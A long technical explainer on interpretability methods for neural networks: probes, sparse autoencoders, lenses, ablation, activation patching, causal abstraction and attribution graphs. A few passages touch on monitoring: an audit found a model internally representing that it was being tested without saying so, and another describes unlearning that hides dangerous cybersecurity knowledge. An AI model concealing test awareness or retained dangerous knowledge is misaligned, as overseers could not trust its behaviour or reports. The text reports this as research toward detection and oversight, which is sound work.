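A larger probe can supply much more than a constant. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe can learn to label the vector for "walk" as a verb by recognising the word and memorising its label, without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by memory alone. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a part-of-speech label at random and then used that label wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always count as an adjective and "river" always as a preposition. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as

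selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs, with 45 part-of-speech labels. These are the results for its first LSTM layer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

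The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large probe also learned 92.8% of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered that accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, did not reliably help.

Measuring selectivity also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

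*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, but it always has the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone. When the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, control accuracy fell substantially, so the activations must have contributed to it. A low selectivity score can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, or that the layer preserves each word's identity very well.

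Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.01 takes about 6.6.

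Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block she uses a code that treats all K labels as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the second, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next one. If the activations organise the labels in a simple way, the probe learns quickly and the later blocks are cheap. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes many examples, so the code gets long even if the probe eventually becomes accurate.

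Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech / control | Code length in kilobits, part of speech / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

In the first row, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the random labels need a much longer code. Code length was also more stable than accuracy when the researchers changed the size of the probe. However, code length does not settle which layer represents grammar best. Parts of speech have the shortest code in the first LSTM layer, but the gap between real and random labels is largest in the second. The code length for real labels reflects how easily a probe can extract them, while the gap also depends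 on how hard it is to identify the word.

### A board the model never saw

Probes became more interesting when researchers used them to look for information that the input does not state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", without the board or the rules, and the model learned to predict the next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time.

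Knowing what is on each square helps a model predict legal moves reliably. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to predict from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of about 20%, not much lower than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at the model's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so the low error rate could not have come from the probe alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

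The problem was the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

Recovering a disc's colour from "mine" or "yours" requires multiplication. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when m · p = +1. A linear probe can add m and p but not multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even when the activations contain both numbers, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can. Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" is useful because the rules are the same for both players, so the model can use the same computations on every turn.

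Therefore, when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in another form, even a simple one. The larger probe did succeed, but its success led the first team to the wrong conclusion about how the model stores the board.

### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

A probe can detect only information that researchers have labeled. To discover what else a model represents, they need methods that work without labels. The simplest is to take a single unit and collect the texts that activate it most. In transformers, researchers usually study neurons, the units inside the feed-forward part of each layer.

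Many neurons looked incoherent when researchers did this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation has been superposition. Work published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses this term for a network that represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. For example, two units can hold three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

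d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). Comparing it with the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative results correctly leaves only the first feature. But the first unit reacts to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither has a single meaning. The scheme fails when too many features occur together. All three at full strength add up to (0, 0), the same activation as when none is present. The scheme works well only if features are rare, as most properties of text are.

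*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three possible causes of polysemanticity besides superposition. In the easiest to picture, a network has as many dimensions as features, but the features' directions do not line up with individual units. For example, two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not interfere with each other, but each unit responds to both.

### Sparse autoencoders

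A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions without being told what they mean. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector z, computes a strength fᵢ for each of a large set of learned directions dᵢ, and adds the directions back together:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · z + bᵢ)

ẑ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The vectors eᵢ and constants bᵢ determine when each direction switches on. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

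‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength and is weighted by λ. Developers keep the length of each dᵢ fixed because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The example with three directions shows why the penalty is necessary. The activation (1, 0) equals d₁, but since the three directions add up to zero, it also equals 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.5d₃. Both versions have zero reconstruction error, but the total strength is 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the version with one active feature. The penalty also makes the strength too low. With λ = 0.1, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction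 lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. Later designs avoid this, for instance by allowing a fixed number of active directions and dropping the penalty.

Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal language. A person or another language model names each feature by reading the texts that activate it. However, the training objective does not measure whether a feature has a clear meaning or how the model uses it, and sparse autoencoders can produce features with convincing names even from networks with random weights.

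### Translating activations into words

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires no training. A transformer turns its final residual stream into scores for every possible next token by multiplying it by an output matrix W. The logit lens applies the same step to the stream after an earlier layer ℓ:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(rₗ))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. The result is a list of the words the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The list often becomes more sensible from layer to layer until it reaches the final answer. In early layers it can be nonsense, because the stream there is not yet in the form the output matrix expects. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, and the newer Jacobian lens takes account of how later layers respond to small changes in the stream.

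Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions of activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

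That support matters because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could in principle misinform a human reader while details of its wording still help to rebuild the activation. These descriptions are also far more fluent than a list of active features, which makes their mistakes harder to notice.

### How useful are the directions?

If sparse autoencoders find the units a model computes with, their features should help with practical tasks. In 2025, several teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods and found the autoencoders' results disappointing.

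In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The important test used kinds of request absent from the training data, such as new tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe on the activations did almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless.

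Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that might favour sparse autoencoder features. They used 113 classification datasets and made the task harder with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change between training and test data. The features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to those methods did not consistently improve the best result available.

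Other researchers tested steering, which adds a direction to the activations during a run to push the output towards a concept. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that changed activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. A better way to detect a concept was to take the average activation on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it.

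Steering had worked poorly partly because of how features were chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that a feature can be active on texts about a concept without making the model write about it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and worked nearly as well as methods trained on labelled examples.

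These comparisons also favour probes because they use labelled data. A researcher who has labelled examples of harmful requests already knows what to look for, and a probe is trained directly on those labels. Sparse autoencoders are meant for cases in which nobody knows what to look for, and accuracy on a labelled dataset is weak evidence of how well they work in those cases. The auditing benchmark of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is a better test of discovery. AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents with the baseline tools.

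Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

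### Are neurons legible after all?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed that a typical neuron mixed too many functions to be interpreted on its own. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* states the usual view that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. In October 2026, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire started a dispute about whether this is true.

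In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and other researchers misread the early evidence. The most famous polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, an image model, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on flaws in the architecture and weak tools. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with ordinary improvements developed since, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

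He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately. He warns that these percentages are preliminary and depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job. In an earlier project that he started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 1.7% of the explanations captured more than half of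 the variation in their neuron's activity. The two projects' figures measure different things, so comparing them exaggerates the progress.

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the reactions. Christopher Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. However, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) called the field's pace of innovation incredible and noted a rapidly growing number of successes.

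Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right because they refer to different kinds of understanding. Correctly naming every neuron in a model would still not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is not yet known how much combinations of neurons matter.

Two groups published more detailed evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study that includes Cammarata, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each run increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then described each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison was with random text, most of which would be about something else, so the task was easier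 than the accuracy suggests.

A harder test was to replace a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions are therefore informative about what strong activity does, though less precise about weak activity. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

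Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

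In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. The earlier results for sparse autoencoders were similar, but finding a neuron doesn't require training a second network. The November studies make it hard to argue that most neurons are unreadable, but they give much less support to the idea that reading neurons one by one will explain a whole model.

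### Present, but perhaps not used

We can add a second cell to Hao's network that counts the letters of the string, and give it a weight of zero in the final comparison. A linear probe would recover the length of every string perfectly, with high selectivity and a short code. A sparse autoencoder could find a direction for length, and anyone looking at the cell would immediately see what it counts. The network would still give the same answers, because nothing downstream uses the cell.

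Trained models can also hold information that does not show in their answers. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers can read a model's activations to establish that information is present and how easily a simple classifier can extract it. To show that the model uses the information, they need to intervene, for example with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and tests whether the model's predictions get worse.

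## Does the model use the information found in its state?

In Hao's counting network with the idle second cell, if we set the length to zero at the end of a run on aaab, the output does not change. If we set the lead to zero instead, the output changes from True to False.

Trained models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied a version of BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Doing this well requires working out how the noun phrases in the two sentences relate. Using probes, the researchers found this relation in nearly every part of the model they examined, and measuring selectivity did not change this result. But when they intervened on the model, they found only a few places where the relation affected the answer.

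Experiments on a network are easy to control, because researchers can repeat a run with only one number changed. Choosing the new value for that number is the hard part.

### Switching a part off

Ablation replaces an activation with a value that holds no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the activation's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value from a run on another input.

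The counting network's cell holds 0.924 at the end of aaab. Zero ablation makes the output 0, which is below the threshold, so the answer becomes False. Mean ablation does the same if the dataset consists of all sixteen four-letter strings, because their leads average zero. With resampling, the result depends on the string we draw. Five of the sixteen strings have more a's than b's, so the answer stays True for those five, and we have to average over many draws.

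Zero is a reasonable choice here because it represents a tie, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that it has no special meaning in most networks. Suppose a unit's value is 5 on every input. The unit carries no information, but later layers may depend on that constant 5, so setting it to zero can do a lot of damage. Mean ablation would correctly do no damage, because it would leave the unit at 5.

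When an ablation ruins the output, the model depended on the ablated part for those inputs. We still don't know which information in that part mattered, since one activation vector can encode the language of the text, its subject and much else.

### Erasing one property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to remove a single property and leave everything else alone. They trained a linear probe to predict the property and then removed the direction it used from every activation. For a direction w of length 1, this means replacing z with

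z′ = z − (w · z) w

so that w · z′ is zero and the probe has nothing left to read. They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label.

They applied this erasure to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still produced the right word. It had done so 94% of the time before the erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

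| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

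Probes identified the ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing (58.5%), but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing a property hurt the predictions. BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because the table covers only the final step from the last layer to the predicted word. When the researchers hid the words from the model and erased the boundaries in its middle layers, its accuracy fell somewhat.

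The damage also varied by part of speech. Removing part-of-speech information lowered the model's accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on hidden nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

The first row of the table is weak evidence. To erase grammatical relations, the method removed up to 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, which leaves little information of any kind. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the original method could not show that BERT used the property.

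They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection takes the average activation of the words with a given label, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. For grammatical relations, this meant removing 41 directions instead of 779. Word accuracy fell to 79.5%, against 94.0% after removing 41 random directions, so BERT does seem to use grammatical relations. LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about the property, gave similar results. For the twelve parts of speech, mean projection reduced accuracy only to 86.9%, compared with 61.9% in the original study. Much of the drop in accuracy in that study therefore probably came from other information that its method also removed.

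As a further check, both teams gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection, but reached only 87% for grammatical relations after the original method.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the model's activations on the Colosseum prompt, runs the model on the Louvre prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved value, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the parts that handle the language of the prompt, because both prompts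 name the same building.

The run with the desired behaviour is usually called clean and the other one corrupted. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the effect of a patch as a fraction:

recovered effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean output.

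On the counting network, let aaab be the clean string, with output 0.728, and abbb the corrupted one, with output −0.728. We copy the cell from the aaab run into the abbb run and let the network read the remaining letters of abbb. If we copy after two letters, the cell holds 0.924. The last two b's reduce it to 0, so the output is 0 and the score is (0 + 0.728)/(0.728 + 0.728) = 0.5. The table gives the results for all four positions and for copying in the opposite direction.

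| Cell copied after letter | Output of abbb with aaab's cell | Recovered effect | Answer | Output of aaab with abbb's cell | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.728 | 0 | False | 0.728 | True |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | False | 0 | False |
| 3 | 0.728 | 1.0 | True | −0.728 | False |
| 4 | 0.728 | 1.0 | True | −0.728 | False |

The strings differ in their second and third letters. After the second letter, the cell contains half of the difference, because the network has read only one of the two letters that cause it. After the third, the cell contains the whole difference. The cell therefore holds a count that the network updates with each letter it reads. If we had recorded only the answer, the patch after the second letter would have looked like a complete failure.

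The score after the first letter is 0 because the cell holds 0.462 in both runs, so the patch replaces a number with itself. The network may still use its cell at that point, but patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find the parts of the model that deal with the person, but not the parts that prepare the model to name a country.

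### Necessary and sufficient

In the second row of the table, copying abbb's cell into aaab changes the answer from True to False, but copying aaab's cell into abbb leaves the answer False. For this pair of strings, the right cell content after two letters is necessary for the answer True but not sufficient, because the third letter also matters.

Researchers call a patch from the clean run into the corrupted one denoising, and the reverse noising. Denoising tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to explain why the results can differ. In the first, a part C responds only when both A and B are active. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. In the second, C responds when at least one of them is active.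 Restoring either one is enough, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works. A researcher who used only noising on the second circuit would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

Denoising can also overstate the importance of parts near the output. The score of 1.0 after the last letter of aaab is unsurprising, since the network computes its answer from that cell alone. In a transformer, a late component that receives the results of earlier ones may restore the whole behaviour by itself, even if the earlier ones are also important.

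### Testing a whole hypothesis

A patch can show that a location matters without showing what the location represents. Geiger and colleagues therefore start from an algorithm the network might implement, and test whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activation in the network.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it computes the sum of the first two at some location L and then adds the third. This algorithm's intermediate sum is 3 on the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 on (4, 5, 6). If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace its intermediate sum with the one from the second, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. An interchange intervention does the same to the network by copying the activations at L from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds the sum of the first two numbers and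 the network uses it as hypothesized, the network also returns 12.

When the two agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it leaves out detail but represents the causes correctly.

The method can refute the idea, suggested by a probe on four-letter strings, that the cell in Hao's network stores the number of a's. Suppose the network compared that number with half the length of the string. We copy the final cell from a run on aabbb, which has two a's, into the end of a run on abb. The hypothesis predicts that the answer will change to True, because two is more than half of three. But the answer remains False, because both strings have a lead of minus one and so both cells hold −0.462.

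Geiger and colleagues gave particular weight to swaps like this one, where the hypothesis predicts a different answer. They tested all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and searched for the largest set of examples on which the network and the algorithm gave the same answer for every pair. These sets were substantial for BERT, which got 88% of the test questions right, and much smaller for an LSTM, which got 46% right. The best match for the relation between two noun phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of an adjective in the first sentence.

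Perfect agreement is rare, so researchers now usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. The measure is the kind of graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, but it applies only to the inputs that researchers tested.

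A variable may be spread across several units or locations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns which directions in the activations to swap. However, a sufficiently flexible search can also find a match for a wrong hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to cover most of the field's other methods, including patching, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering.

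### From patches to circuits

To find a circuit, researchers usually begin by patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position, which shows roughly where the relevant information is. They then patch individual attention heads and feed-forward layers. Path patching shows which component passes information to which, because it changes only what one chosen component receives from another. The other patches don't show this because each one affects everything later in the model.

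The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behaviour with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of these classes, name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the name of the subject, John.

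The choice of corrupted sentence determines what patching can find. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" shows where the model stores the name itself. Swapping the two names at the start of the sentence shows where it stores the position of the correct name, because the correct name stays the same.

Researchers test a circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was missing anything or contained unnecessary parts. The results supported their explanation but pointed to gaps in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a high standard for such claims. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples not used to find the circuit.

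### Attribution graphs

Circuits made of whole heads and layers are hard to interpret when each part does several jobs. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* first replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the feed-forward layers compute.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. The substitute does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt they added error terms to make up the difference. They also kept the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. They then drew a graph with features as nodes and arrows showing how strongly one feature affected another on that prompt. Finally, they removed the weak connections and grouped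 features with related meanings.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

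The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would not be expected to name California's capital.

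Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can't show why a head attended to a particular position. Some of the checks are bound to succeed because the intervention method holds earlier layers' activations at values that agree with the graph. The researchers therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

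### Activations the model never produces

When we first intervened on aaab, we set the cell to 0 after the third letter. No string can produce that state, because the lead after three letters is always odd. This doesn't distort the result in this network, which adds or subtracts 0.462 whatever the cell holds. A larger network may treat an impossible state differently from the states it normally reaches.

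Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily such states arise. Suppose that all of a model's natural activations lie inside a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point on the far right with the vertical coordinate of a point at the very top gives a new point 1.41r from the centre, well outside the circle, although both coordinates came from real runs. The researchers also found divergence from natural activations in all three common methods they tested, including sparse autoencoders. They note that some experiments in Lindsey and colleagues' study multiplied feature values by up to 15.

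They also built a small network in which such a patch appears to confirm a mechanism that does not exist in normal runs. The network has three hidden units and answers A when at least one of them is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers subtracted the average activation for class B from the average for class A and added the difference to a class B input. The answer changed to A, as expected, but for one of the two class B inputs, the change came entirely from the third unit.

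Other departures are harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of a value, a patch that sets it to 2 has the same effect as one that sets it to 200. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim being made, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. Their partial remedy, for methods that learn which directions to swap, is a training penalty that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, it also helped the learned directions work on new classes. Even with the penalty, a hidden unit may still become active.

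A simpler precaution is to measure and report how far patched activations depart from their normal range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training, includes a patching tool that flags large departures. Grant and colleagues also recommend repeating an intervention in varied contexts, because a patch that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another.

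### Other parts seem to compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads that had contributed little began to supply the name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar result for whole layers in a larger model. After the researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect on the answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the second layer made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that had added 10 points to the right word's score would lower the score by only 3, so an ablation study would rank that layer far too low.

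*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation after ablating individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied from head to head. It is unclear why training would produce this effect, since nobody ablates the model during training.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the model only appears to compensate for the damage. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right word's score, and a later part always subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 3. If we remove the first part, the second has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 3, not 10, even though the second part follows the same rule as before. If this is right, a small ablation effect can be an accurate measure of what a part contributes once the rest of the model has responded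 to it.

A single ablation can't distinguish such a counterweight from a real backup, because both raise the score when the first part is gone. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the first part's activation in steps. They used pairs of true and false statements and defined a dose λ, which is 1 when the activation has its normal value, −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

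E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later part's contribution to the right answer, "own" is the share that doesn't depend on the first part, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

The researchers tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they varied the one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of its preference for the right answer. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably, with 52 counteracting the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two new doses with a median error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven counteracted the signal.

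Different kinds of ablation give different results because they apply different doses. In the counting network, zero is halfway between the final cells of aaab (0.924) and abbb (−0.924), so zero ablation is a dose of 0. For the pair aaaa (1.848) and aabb (0), zero is the value for aabb, so zero ablation of aaaa is a complete swap, a dose of −1. Researchers can compare their results if they choose the dose themselves.

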